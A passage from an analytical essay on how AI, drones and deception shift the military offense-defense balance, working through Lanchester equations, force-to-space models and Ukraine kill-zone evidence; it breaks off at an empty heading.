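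Geist and Blumenthal base their case on the hider's better knowledge of its own forces. The hider can measure them in detail, while the finder has to build its software from noisy, incomplete and possibly false data about them. But the hider also needs to know which sensors and algorithms the enemy uses, and the enemy keeps those secret and can change them. The hider may not learn whether a deception worked until the enemy fires. Geist and Blumenthal acknowledge that deception takes resources away from fighting and is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it. In the Second World War, British deception planners used amateurish methods but still convinced Germany that the Allies would land at the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy. Planning software might make such successes less dependent on talent.

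Armies seem to take the idea seriously. Corn (2026), in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, writes that generative AI for deception is developing rapidly, including synthetic radar, sound and heat signatures. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that Chinese troops are learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed junk data into an opponent's systems. None of this measures how well AI-planned deception works against a modern army that expects it. Corn also raises the legal problem that a false signature may draw fire onto civilians at the false location. A defender using false signatures on its own territory would often put its own citizens at risk.

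### Whether fusion is too hard for computers

ScienceBlog reports a mathematical argument that favors hiders, which is that information fusion is "NP-hard," so no amount of processing power guarantees an answer fast enough to matter. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly.

The claim is correct for a standard version of sensor fusion. Known methods quickly find the best match between two sensors' detections, even for thousands of objects. With three or more sensors, finding the best overall match is NP-hard. If three sensors each detect the same 20 vehicles, there are about 6 × 10^36 ways to match the detections.

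But NP-hardness describes how hard it is to find the exact best answer in the worst case. Most of those matches are absurd, because detections 50 kilometers apart at the same moment cannot come from one vehicle. Software can discard them and break the problem into small clusters. A finder also rarely needs the best match for every object, and a good approximation is usually enough to aim a drone. Hiders can push the problem back toward the worst case by crowding decoys around real vehicles, so many matches look plausible. Geist and Blumenthal expect fog of war machines to exploit the approximations in this way.

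NP-hardness also does not prove that the running time grows exponentially. Nobody has ruled out a fast exact method, because it is still unknown whether every problem in NP has a fast solution (the P versus NP question). But a method that avoids exponential growth might still be too slow to help the finder much. For example, a running time of 2^(n/log₂ n) steps grows more slowly than any exponential, but it is about 10^30 steps for a problem of size n = 1,000.

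The RAND study has a better argument, which does not depend on computing speed. As ScienceBlog reports it, even a superintelligent AI cannot analyze information it does not have. If a decoy and a tank give the same readings on every available sensor, a faster algorithm cannot tell them apart, and the 33 percent in the last row of the table does not change. The finder needs another kind of sensor, a closer look, or enough time to notice that the decoy never refuels.

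### How transparent the battlefield is

The argument that the battlefield will become transparent starts from the number of sensors. Christian Brose, head of strategy at the weapons company Anduril, predicted that as sensors improve "there will be nowhere to hide." Scharre's forecast in *Hyperwar* is more moderate. He expects AI to make the battlefield more transparent and lethal and hiding increasingly difficult, which would make camouflage and decoys more valuable. A hider has to keep fooling several kinds of sensor at once, because a single detection may be enough for the finder.

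Skeptics reply that such forecasts have a poor record. Geist and Blumenthal recall that around 2000 US admiral Bill Owens expected American commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone", and that two decades later they still could not. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) argues that believers in transparency overlook the enemy's decision-making, which remains vulnerable to deception no matter how much data sensors collect. A photograph of a column does not show whether it is the main attack or a feint. Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* advises planners to treat transparency as an opportunity, since an enemy who watches everything will also see whatever the planners choose to show.

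Geist and Blumenthal wrote before the full-scale war in Ukraine, where the kill zone has grown to 15 kilometers or more. That growth counts against their skepticism, at least within range of small drones. Vehicles and groups of soldiers moving near the front are now very hard to hide. But small groups that keep still can hide even there, as the riflemen in the undergrowth did for ten days. The evidence fits a battlefield where large or moving forces near the front are easy to detect, while small, still ones and commanders' intentions are much harder to detect.

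### Whom concealment serves

Attackers need concealment only until the assault begins, but defenders need it for as long as they hold the ground. If the enemy has a 5 percent chance each day of finding any given hidden unit, an attacking unit that assembles for two days has a 90 percent chance of escaping notice, while a defensive position that has to last 60 days has only a 5 percent chance.

The comparison changes when the attack involves many units. If it needs 20, the chance that the enemy finds none of them in two days is about 13 percent, and a single discovery may give away the plan. A defender who is found loses only that position, while the rest of the line stays hidden. AI on either side can also greatly change the odds of surprise. If better recognition doubles each unit's daily chance of discovery from 5 to 10 percent, the chance that all 20 stay hidden falls from 13 percent to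 1.5 percent. If better deception halves the daily chance of discovery to 2.5 percent, the chance that all 20 stay hidden rises to 36 percent.

An attacker can achieve surprise without hiding all its units. Germany knew in 1944 that an invasion was coming but was wrong about where. An attacker today could let the enemy see preparations in three sectors and strike in only one, which could leave the defender's reserves in the wrong place for the first day or two. *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), a report on lessons from Ukraine, lists uncrewed systems and AI among six key technologies that influence military deception, and both could help stage the false preparations.

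This help fades once the assault begins, because the attackers have to cross the ground and their movement reveals them. The defenders' decoys keep drawing fire throughout the battle. With the numbers in the table's last row, an attacker who wants to strike 45 real launchers has to fire at about 136 objects, which triples the ammunition needed. AI-planned deception therefore seems likely to help attackers most in the opening days of a war and defenders more as it goes on.

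Geist and Blumenthal instead think deception could become so effective that states can no longer judge whether offense or defense has the advantage, and they expect a more nervous world as a result. But uncertainty can also restrain an attacker, and Cogan and Panda count it among the benefits of drones for Taiwan. A government that merely hopes to gain from a war may call off an invasion if it cannot tell how many of the launchers across the strait are real, but one that expects to be attacked soon may strike first because of the same uncertainty.

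## How greater firepower changes attrition

If weapons improve on both sides, defenders kill approaching troops faster, but attackers also kill defenders faster. The rough rule that firepower favors the defense accounts only for the first effect. Lanchester's equations for continuous fire help show which effect is larger.

### Two armies that can see each other

M. Osipov in Russia arrived at Lanchester's equations independently. Let A be the number of attackers still fighting and D the number of defenders. Let a be the number of defenders that one attacker kills per hour, and b the number of attackers that one defender kills per hour. Every shooter can see an enemy to aim at and switches to another as soon as that one falls. The two forces then shrink at the rates

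dA/dt = −bD and dD/dt = −aA.

Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*, identify the winner by following the quantity aA² − bD². Its rate of change is

2aA(−bD) − 2bD(−aA) = 0,

so it keeps its starting value throughout the battle. If that value is positive, the attackers can't be the side that runs out, because with A at zero the quantity could not be positive. The attackers therefore win if

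aA² > bD²,

and √(A² − (b/a)D²) of them survive. This is Lanchester's square law. Numbers count twice because an extra soldier adds fire and also gives the enemy one more target to deal with.

Suppose 100 attackers meet 60 defenders, and everyone kills 0.1 enemies per hour. The attackers win after about seven hours with 80 survivors. If both sides have weapons ten times as lethal, aA² and bD² both grow tenfold, so the gains cancel and the attackers still win with 80 survivors, but the battle lasts only 42 minutes.

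An existing defensive advantage stays the same when both sides' weapons improve equally. Under Lanchester's square law, if trenches make each defender four times as lethal as each attacker, the attackers need twice the defenders' numbers, however good the weapons are. The old 3:1 rule of thumb would follow from this law only if each defender were nine times as lethal as each attacker.

The same result can be put in terms of money. If an attacking unit costs c_A and a defending unit costs c_D, the attack just succeeds when

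defender's spending / attacker's spending = (c_D / c_A) × √(a/b).

A higher ratio means an easier attack. Doubling the defenders' lethality alone lowers the ratio by 29 percent, while halving the price of their units lowers it by 50 percent. Defenders therefore gain more from cheaper units than from deadlier ones, as long as the attacker's units don't get cheaper too. Davis calculates that the price of one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, would buy more than 130 first-person-view drones. Even if only one drone in ten succeeded, they would have 13 times the Javelin's effect, but an attacker can buy the same drones.

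Under the square law, an attacker also benefits from being able to choose where to fight. Suppose 120 attackers face three separate garrisons, each with 60 equally lethal defenders. If 40 attackers go to each garrison, all 120 die after killing only about 46 defenders in total. If all 120 go to one garrison, they destroy it and about 104 survive. Slavík and Švígler prove a general version for an army that knows the enemy's layout and wants to inflict the greatest losses. Its best plan is to send each garrison either nobody or exactly enough attackers to destroy it, with at most one exception. AI that reveals the layout would make such an attack easier to plan, but the attackers would still have to mass without attracting strikes.

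### Forces that arrive in pieces

Equal improvements in firepower cancel out only if both sides have their whole force in the fight from the start. Suppose the 100 attackers in the earlier example arrive in five groups of 20, an hour apart. With the slower weapons, the groups build up faster than the 60 defenders can kill them, and the attackers win with about 65 survivors. If both sides' weapons are ten times as lethal, the defenders destroy each group before the next one arrives and win with 40 survivors.

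If 60 attackers strike a post of 20 defenders, and four more groups of 20 come to its aid at hourly intervals, the defenders win with slower weapons but the attackers win with faster ones. Faster killing therefore favors the side whose forces are together at the start. That could be an attacker who has achieved surprise, or a defender facing small groups that cross the kill zone one after another.

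*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay 2005) shows more generally that if a force splits into N equal parts that fight one after another, its fighting strength falls by a factor of N. Dispersal protects attackers from drones while they cross, but they lose strength in this way if they can't regroup before the assault.

### When one side stays hidden

The square law assumes that everyone can aim. Soldiers who know only roughly where the enemy is have to fire into the whole area, and MacKay explains that they then kill in proportion to how densely the enemy occupies it. Deitchman (1962), in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, analyzed a fight between a hidden force that aims and a visible one that cannot. If the defenders are the hidden side, the equations become

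dA/dt = −bD and dD/dt = −aAD.

Here a has a new meaning. It is the fraction of the remaining defenders that one attacker kills per hour. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dA/dD = b/(aA), or aA dA = b dD, so the quantity aA²/2 − bD stays constant. The attackers win if

aA²/2 > bD.

Area fire becomes less effective as it causes casualties, because the same shells fall among fewer people. Defenders can weaken it by spreading out. In MacKay's version, doubling the area they occupy halves the attrition coefficient a, even if neither side's weapons change.

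The table gives the number of attackers that would exactly match 60 defenders. In the invented starting case, each soldier who can aim kills 0.1 enemies per hour, and area fire initially kills a tenth as many as aimed fire. In the last column, aimed fire is ten times as lethal for both sides and area fire is unchanged.

| What the attackers can aim at | Attackers needed at first | Attackers needed after aimed fire improves |
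|---|---|---|
| All the defenders | 60 | 60 |
| None of the defenders | about 270 | about 850 |
| Enough defenders to aim a tenth of their fire | about 150 | about 185 |

Greater firepower most clearly favors the defense when the attackers can't see any of the defenders. Improvements in aimed fire then help only the defenders, and the force needed to beat them more than triples.

But the defenders' advantage depends on nearly perfect concealment. In the starting case, attackers who can aim even a tenth of their fire need only a little over half as many soldiers as attackers who can aim none of it. Better weapons raise that requirement only modestly, because aimed fire soon causes most of the defenders' losses. However lethal aimed fire becomes, the number of attackers needed never rises above about 190. The calculation assumes that the attackers can keep aiming a tenth of their fire until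 the end, which would be hard if the last defenders were the best hidden.

AI that finds hidden defenders moves the fight toward the first row of the table, where the square law applies. Military modelers studied the value of such intelligence well before modern AI. *Optimizing fire allocation in a NCW-type model* (2020) traces work that added intelligence to Deitchman's equations, and reports that intelligence is decisive in one version about counter-terrorism. Decoys restore part of the defenders' advantage. If only one apparent target in three is real, the attackers' aimed fire is a third as effective, and it takes about 104 attackers to match 60 visible defenders.

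In these equations, hiding helps whichever side does it. Deitchman's hidden force was the attacker. He showed that guerrillas could defeat defending regulars who had more soldiers and weapons overall, provided the guerrillas used tactics that made up for their weaknesses. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) reverses the roles in what it calls the ambush model, where the attacker uses area fire and the hidden defender uses aimed fire.

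If neither side can see the other, both use area fire. The attackers then win if aA > bD, and equal gains in lethality again cancel out. More firepower therefore helps the defense in these models when the attackers are easier to find and hit than the defenders, as they usually are when crossing open ground.

### Quantity against quality

The square law also underlies an argument by Burdette and his RAND colleagues that AI favors large numbers of weapons over a few excellent ones. In the example that ScienceBlog reports from their study, one air force has 300 superb autonomous jets and the other has 950 cheaper drones. Each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone, so the fighting strengths are

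jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000
drones: 950² = 902,500.

The drones win with about 304 left. The margin is narrow, since 900 drones would only tie. In this calculation, each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone, which is different from ScienceBlog's description of the jets as able to kill nine aircraft for every one they lose. Because the jets are so outnumbered, they would shoot down only about 2.8 drones for each jet lost at the start of the battle.

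The RAND team estimates that in 1945 Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Under Lanchester's square law, three times as many Mustangs would have offset that advantage. The team suggests that no side is likely to gain a much larger advantage in quality over a sophisticated opponent.

In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total. The RAND team thinks AI could reverse this because an autonomous aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat, life support or pilot training. Its owner can also store it for years, like a missile, and test it occasionally. The team estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie. If the 300 superior jets and the 950 drones that defeat them were priced like these two aircraft,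 the drone force would cost about two-thirds as much as the jets.

Under the square law, the cheaper aircraft is the better purchase if its price advantage exceeds the square root of its disadvantage in lethality. The jet is nine times as lethal as the drone, and the square root of nine is three, so the drone's price advantage of 4.7 is more than enough. The argument weakens if the drones can't all fight at once. MacKay describes a "target-rich environment" in which a few excellent units always have something to shoot at, while the larger force can't use all its units at once. In the early stages at least, such a battle may follow a linear law, under which strength is lethality times numbers. The 300 jets would then equal 2,700 drones, so a price advantage of 4.7 would be too small.

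Coordination matters for the same reason. If the 950 drones arrive in two waves of 475, the jets defeat both waves and about 200 of them survive. RAND's conclusion therefore holds only if the drones have software and communications that let a large force attack together, as well as cheap airframes. The square law also assumes continuous fire, whereas drones and missiles strike in salvos.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. Both attackers and defenders can buy them, so precise mass doesn't by itself make conquest easier or harder. It helps the defense if defenders can use simpler machines than attackers need. For example, a drone that waits near its launcher needs less range than one that has to accompany an advance.

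### How well the equations fit real battles

Analysts have long used Lanchester's equations to compute losses, a step that Fain's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (1977) called one of the most critical parts of any combat model. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes, however, that the equations describe two isolated forces without reinforcements, and that simulations of particular battles have diverged from the historical record. The equations account for terrain only through the coefficients a and b, which stay fixed even when the fighting moves from a field into a town.

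In the basic equations, both sides also fight until one is gone. Real armies usually stop much earlier, and morale helps determine when. Suppose that in the battle between 100 attackers and 60 defenders, the attackers give up after losing 10 percent of their force and the defenders after losing 40 percent. The attackers stop first, with 90 soldiers facing about 41, although they would have won a fight to the finish. Equal gains in lethality still don't change the result, because both sides take the same losses in the same order, only faster.

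The square law's best-known success is Iwo Jima, the 36-day American assault on a Japanese-held island in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports that in a recent reanalysis, the square law accounts for 99 percent of the variation in the data. But a linear law accounts for 90 percent, and a logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers, accounts for 94 percent. The paper's own data for the battle are daily figures for American strength, which can hardly distinguish Lanchester's model from Deitchman's. Both models use the same equation for the attackers' losses and differ only in how fast the defenders die. This is a serious limitation because the Japanese fought largely from bunkers and tunnels.

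The equations fit much worse at Kursk, the German-Soviet battle of 1943. Researchers compared the basic laws with two weeks of daily casualties and found a poor fit, even when they divided the battle into phases and gave different weights to different forces. The rates at which the armies killed each other kept changing, which *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* attributes to factors such as terrain and tactical adaptation. MacKay expects poor fits because accurate daily records are more likely to survive from a series of small engagements than from the constant slaughter that the model assumes.

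Jerome Bracken, who studied the 1944 Ardennes campaign, tried a more flexible version of the square law, in which each side's losses are proportional to its own numbers raised to a power q and the enemy's numbers raised to a power p. A side's fighting strength is then its numbers raised to the power 1 + p − q, multiplied by its lethality. The square law is the case where p is 1 and q is 0. MacKay cites an analysis of a range of battles that suggested 0.45 for p and 0.75 for q, which makes the exponent 0.7 instead of 2. With that exponent, a force whose units were one-ninth as lethal would need about 23 times the enemy's numbers to match it, compared with three times under the square law.

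This is evidence against applying RAND's arithmetic to ground war. It is weaker evidence against the aircraft example, because Lanchester meant his law for air combat and the best-known tests use land battles. The best-fitting exponents also vary so much between battles that MacKay considers such models of little use for predicting a particular battle.

The claim that equal gains in firepower cancel out is better supported than the square law itself. It holds for every exponent in Bracken's version, because the same factor multiplies both sides' strength. It also has some historical support. Robert Helmbold, an American military analyst, found that defenders' average advantage in battle has hardly changed since 1600, although weapons have become far more lethal. But armies also spread out and dug in over those centuries, and commanders tend to attack where they expect to win, so the steady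 average doesn't show the effect of firepower alone.

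## How larger robotic forces affect breakthroughs

Although equal gains in firepower may cancel out, an invasion can end differently if both sides' forces grow equally in number, because the front doesn't get any longer. Military writers study this effect through the force-to-space ratio, the amount of force a side has per kilometer of front. Cheap robots could raise this ratio on both sides much faster than recruiting soldiers could.

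### The search for a minimum density

Basil Liddell Hart, a British military theorist, argued in 1960 that a defender needs enough troops to cover the front with "a closely interwoven network of fire." An attacker would need more than three times the defender's strength to overcome a front held above that minimum, but even a modest attack could succeed against one held below it. *Defense at Low Force Levels* (Biddle, Gray and colleagues, 1991) traces the history of the idea. By Liddell Hart's figures, defenders used 20,000 men per mile in the Napoleonic Wars and 5,000 late in the American Civil War, while the Boers held their lines against Britain around 1900 with 600 to 800 per mile. He attributed the decline to better weapons, transport and communications. His figures are rough because some include reserves and others don't.

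Such calculations misled planners more than once. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German General Staff until 1905, calculated that a French line long enough to stop a German sweep through Belgium would have about four men per meter, which might be thin enough to break. The French calculated that the sweep would leave the Germans with only two men per meter, so they discounted the possibility of such an attack. In the late 1930s, Liddell Hart thought France had enough troops on its frontier to be safe from invasion.

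The rule of thumb that attackers need a 3:1 advantage at the point of attack also has weak support. Liddell Hart's own cases include German defenders who held out for long periods against odds of five or even seven to one. The Dupuy Institute compared three versions of the rule with historical combat data and found no support for any of them. RAND's version predicts a force ratio at which both sides lose the same share of their troops, but only one of 628 data points came close to it. Attackers may still need superior numbers at the point of attack, but no single ratio fits every battle.

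### A race to the point of attack

By the late 1980s, most estimates put the minimum force needed to hold a front at about one division for every 25 to 30 kilometers. Biddle and his colleagues denied that any fixed minimum exists. They described an invasion as a race between the attacker, who masses at a place the defender doesn't know in advance, and the defender, who has had to cover the whole front and must rush reserves there. Terrain limits how many vehicles fit into the first assault wave, so a larger attacking army has more follow-on forces but the same first wave. A larger defending army can be stronger everywhere, so when both armies grow, the opening odds shift toward the defender.

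The team built a computer model of a Soviet attack on NATO in central Europe. With both sides at the limits of the arms treaty then being put in place, the attacker gained 31 kilometers. It gained 54 kilometers when both sides had half those forces, and 52 when they had a quarter. At very low force levels the gain falls toward zero, because the attacker has too few troops to hold the ground it takes. Unequal cuts were far more dangerous. When NATO cut its forces to half its limit and the Soviet Union kept its full allowance, the attacker gained 116 kilometers even without its eastern European allies.

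The team found these mild effects by assuming that a thinner defense would also use deeper positions, larger reserves and more counterattacks. When the team held the depth of the defense roughly constant, the line collapsed once the defender had fewer than about 40,000 armored vehicles or their equivalent on an 850-kilometer front. An army that fails to adapt may therefore need a minimum density of forces. The team tested its theory against JANUS, a more detailed combat simulation. This is weaker evidence than a test against real campaigns.

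### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an attacker with total force A can strike at any of N points along a front held by a defender with total force D. The defender can't tell which point the attacker will choose, so it spreads its force evenly and has D/N at each. To break through, the attacker needs more than B times the defender's force at the point it attacks. No point has room for a force larger than M, because crowded units block one another's movement, endanger one another and are an easier target for artillery.

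The attacker does best by filling as many points as it can to the limit M. At each of these it loses B × D/N, and whatever is left gets through. If the attacking force exactly fills A/M of the points, the total that gets through is

S = (A/M) × (M − BD/N) = A × (1 − BD/(NM)),

or zero if the expression is negative.

The table uses ten points, a required ratio of 2:1 and a limit of one unit per point. In the third column, both sides have the force given in the first column. In the last two columns, only the defender has that force, and the attacker sends the smallest force that gets one unit through. The final column is the ratio for success, so a higher number means an easier attack.

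| Force on each side | Defenders at each point | Force that gets through | Attackers needed to get one unit through | Ratio for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | impossible | 0 |

For example, if each side has three units, the attacker fills three points with one unit each. At each point, the attacker faces 0.3 defending units, loses 0.6 of its own unit and gets 0.4 through, for a total of 1.2 units across the three points.

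Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling. While the front is nearly empty, growth on both sides mainly lets the attacker make more full-strength assaults on weak positions. As forces keep growing, the extra defenders at each point matter more. With five units, the defender has half a unit at every point, enough to use up the largest assault that fits there. In general, the front closes when D reaches NM/B, and with equal forces the attacker does best at roughly half that level.

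Once the front has closed, no attacking force in the model, however large, gets through. This result depends on the model having only one round of fighting. At five units, one attacking unit and the half unit defending against it destroy each other, so a second wave could get through the gap unless the defender had refilled it. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the basic pattern to survive in a model with several rounds, but hadn't explored this in depth. In practice, keeping the front closed therefore requires quick reinforcement as well as density, as in the race that Biddle and his colleagues describe.

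The results also depend on the model's assumption that losses follow a linear law. If each local fight followed Lanchester's square law instead, with the same 2:1 requirement and an evenly spread defender, about 2.4 units would get through with either three or four units per side, and none with five. Breakthroughs would stop at the same force level as under the linear law, but the attacker's gains would be larger and would last until forces were close to that level.

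Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the model with two campaigns of the Second World War. France fortified only part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line, partly because of the cost, and Germany went around it in 1940. They think it plausible that the defense would have done better if both sides had spent twice as much. In Normandy in 1944, Sword Beach was so congested that the Allies seem to have been near the limit M. If both sides had had much larger forces, Germany might have been able to defend every landing site it considered plausible. If both had had much smaller forces, the Allies might have been unable to land enough troops to achieve their aims. These are reasoned guesses about wars that did not happen, so they do not test the model.

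### What AI does to each quantity

In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish new kinds of force from larger amounts of an existing kind. The first dreadnought battleship was a new kind of force. Britain and Germany then raced to build more of them, which was a change in quantity. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that changes in quantity are easier to forecast, and that drone swarms lend themselves to competition over quantity. If they are right, two states with thinly held borders could face a dangerous period while both are building robots but don't yet have enough to defend the whole front.

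The forecast also holds only if both sides build up their forces. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about Garfinkel and Dafoe's parallel model of cyberattacks, in which defenders' later advantage depends on companies investing in defense. On the ten-point front, if the attacker grows from one unit to five while the defender stays at one, the force that gets through rises from 0.8 to 4.

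A long-range drone can defend several points from one place. If every defending unit can cover two points, the front closes at 2.5 units instead of 5. The gain is smaller when the attacker strikes both points together, because an expendable drone can hit only one target. Long range also lets the attacker's drones join an assault without taking up room on the crowded ground, which raises the attacker's limit M.

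Software that coordinates movement may let machines operate closer together than crewed vehicles, and commanders may accept heavier losses among machines than among soldiers. If M, the packing limit, doubles, the front closes at ten units instead of five. With five units on each side, the attacker then gets two through, where it previously got none. The defender doesn't benefit from the higher limit at that point because its units are spread too thinly to reach even the old one.

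Accurate weapons have the opposite effect, because they make crowding more dangerous. If M falls by half, the front closes at 2.5 units. For ground vehicles near a front full of drones, the effect of accurate weapons is probably the larger of the two. Small flying drones are harder to judge. If a new robot is so small that a hundred times as many fit at each point, a hundredfold increase in both forces leaves both sides at the same place on the curve. Production figures alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a front is close to saturation.

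The force ratio required for a breakthrough, B, rises if drones increase the attacker's losses in crossing open ground relative to the defender's losses in holding it. At a required ratio of 3:1, the front closes at about 3.3 units. But B falls if AI helps the attacker find hidden defenders.

Real defensive lines have weak points, unlike an evenly spread defense. In the model, uneven deployment is safe only as long as the enemy can't see it. Suppose a defender with four units puts half a unit at each of eight points and leaves two empty. An attacker with four units who picks four points at random gets 0.8 units through on average, the same as against an even spread. An attacker whose planning software finds the two gaps sends a full unit through each.

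Surveillance can help the defender even more. In the model, half a unit stops an assault of the maximum size, so a defender who knew where the attack would come could hold with a fraction of the force needed to cover the whole front. Biddle and his colleagues found something similar. In their main case, the defender's reserves start to move about four hours after the attack begins. When the reserves instead started 36 hours before the attack, force density hardly mattered over a wide range. They doubted that a defender could count on so much warning, because an attacker might redirect its leading forces in less time. Autonomous vehicles could make such late changes easier, but AI could also detect them sooner.

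### Whether swarms follow the same pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect OD-scaling wherever four conditions hold. First, a fully defended point must be safe. Second, with enough investment, the defender must be able to defend every point fully. Third, at lower levels of investment, the attacker must be able to exploit points with weaker coverage. Fourth, success at a single point must matter to the attack as a whole, and failure at every point must defeat it.

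Garfinkel and Dafoe apply these conditions to a drone swarm attacking a target, such as a ship, that a second swarm defends. The defending drones could hover, coordinate their movements and destroy several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might fill the airspace around the target. They call OD-scaling plausible here but far from certain. They think missile defense probably doesn't meet the conditions, because interceptors fired in such numbers would get in one another's way.

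Recent swarm simulations give only partial support. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) examines 50 drones attacking a valuable target protected by 1 to 70 defenders. The target's chance of destruction drops sharply around a critical number of defenders, which depends on the attrition model and weapon quality. This resembles the closing of a front, but the number of attackers is fixed, so the result doesn't show what happens when both swarms grow.

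*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives a formula in which the defender needs about twice as many drones as the attacker, after an adjustment for the two sides' weapons. Because this requirement is proportional to the size of the attack, doubling both swarms leaves the result unchanged, so the attacker's advantage doesn't peak and then shift toward defense as the swarms grow. The simulations also show that the defenders' weapons need a minimum range. Below it, the attacking swarm is effectively 10 to 100 times larger, so a defender with short-range drones can't compensate by adding a few more. Growth in numbers may matter more along a front, where the attacker can choose among many separate points, than around a single target.

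### How to tell which side of the peak a front is on

The most direct evidence would come from a front where both sides added forces in the same proportion. If attacks then got farther, force density was below the level at which attacks go farthest, and if they stalled sooner, it was above that level. Comparing crowded sectors with sparse ones is less reliable, because commanders reinforce where they expect trouble and leave difficult terrain thinly held. New weapons also tend to arrive as forces grow, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

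Analysts could also look at what limits each side. M is not yet the attacker's limit if assaults fail while there is still room for more machines at the chosen point, but it probably is if extra machines only add to the wreckage on the approach. The defender's limit depends on how many lethal strikes it can deliver at any point before the attackers get through, and how quickly it can replace what it uses. Counting soldiers would be misleading, since drones cover the gaps in Ukraine's thin infantry lines. But Watling found that Ukrainian drone operators see far more targets than they can hit, which suggests that a defender can have good sensor coverage and still fall short of saturation.

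Even with such evidence, the exact position of the peak would be uncertain. *Setting Conventional Force Requirements* (2011) finds that the standard methods for assessing armies are highly uncertain because the data are unreliable and the key variables depend on context. Exercises with unarmed drones could reduce this uncertainty. Researchers could double both swarms several times without changing their equipment, and count how many attackers get through a defended line each time.

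## What the wars in Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh show

In Ukraine, both armies have spent years adding cheap drones to the same front. Fried's Hudson Institute study, *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, reports that Ukrainian troops received 20,000 drones a month in 2024 and later 200,000 a month. According to NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026), Ukraine's president says the country will make 10 million drones in 2026, and Russia is expected to make more than 7 million. Russia kept attacking throughout, so the war provides a long record of how attackers fared as drones multiplied. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, by contrast, the attacker had far better drones than the defender.

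### The width of the kill zone

In 2023 and 2024, the kill zone was 5 to 10 kilometers deep, according to an analysis by Estonia's International Centre for Defence and Security, quoted by UNITED24 Media. In May 2026, its edge was 15 to 25 kilometers from the front line, according to *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that maps the front daily. That same month, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Robert Brovdi, said the zone extended 25 kilometers or more on each side, according to Levytska's *Kill zone on both sides of front line reaches 25 km* (2026). In October, NPR reported 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometers) on each side. A Ukrainian corps commander expected the zone to reach 30 kilometers by the end of the year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s eastern kill zone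 is 25 km deep*.

Estimates of the kill zone's width differ partly because some count one side of the front line and others count both. Reuters' *Taking you inside the 'kill zone' in Ukraine* describes a strip about 30 kilometers wide, which is 15 on each side if the strip is centered on the line. The Estonian institute's figure for 2025, 35 to 40 kilometers, agrees with ISW's much lower estimate if the institute counted both sides.

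The zone's outer edge is also a matter of judgment. Brovdi bases his figure on how regularly and densely drones strike at a given distance, not on how far a single drone can fly. A truck 20 kilometers behind the front is in danger, but a soldier on foot there is much safer than one near the forward positions, where Watling found that most kills happen. The safest conclusion is that the zone roughly tripled in depth between 2023 and 2026.

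### Casualties from drones

Fried attributes up to 75 percent of combat losses on both sides to drones. Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Both figures are less precise than they look because drones often finish off vehicles that a mine or shell has already stopped. Drones also film what they hit, which mortars do not, so any count that relies on video will overstate the share of losses caused by drones.

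Even so, most drones kill nobody. Ukraine's output of ten million drones a year is about 27,000 a day. Its General Staff counted 68,104 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in November 2026, or about 2,270 a day. If drones caused three-quarters of those casualties, Ukraine made about 16 drones for each casualty they caused. Many of the 16 scouted, hit vehicles or were lost to jamming. At $500 each, 16 drones would cost about $8,000, so Ukraine can afford a low success rate.

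### Smaller groups on both sides

Massed troops are vulnerable to drones, so both armies have broken up their formations. ISW describes Russia's main method of attack since 2025 as infiltration by groups of one to three infantrymen, who slip past Ukrainian positions, gather at a chosen point behind them and then attack a strongpoint, usually as a squad. A Ukrainian brigade near Lyman reported groups of two to four in November 2026 (Vivdych 2026, *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes*). Armored assaults still occur, but a spokesman for Ukraine's National Guard says in Euromaidan Press' *Kill zones everywhere* that mass mechanized attacks across open ground have effectively disappeared.

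The defenders are just as thinly spread. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told NPR that Ukraine has fewer than 10 soldiers per mile in many places. Even the Boers had 600 to 800 per mile, according to Liddell Hart. Ukraine's infantrymen mostly stay underground and report Russian movements to drone crews farther back, who do most of the killing.

Movement has also become very slow. A Ukrainian officer told NPR that one group took four hours to walk a kilometer because its members hid each time they heard a drone. At that pace, the 6 most dangerous kilometers in the earlier crossing example would take 24 hours. For half of the soldiers to survive, each could face no more than about one lethal strike every 35 hours on average. Infiltration can work only if hiding reduces the strike rate by a larger factor than it lengthens the journey.

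### Ground gained and lost

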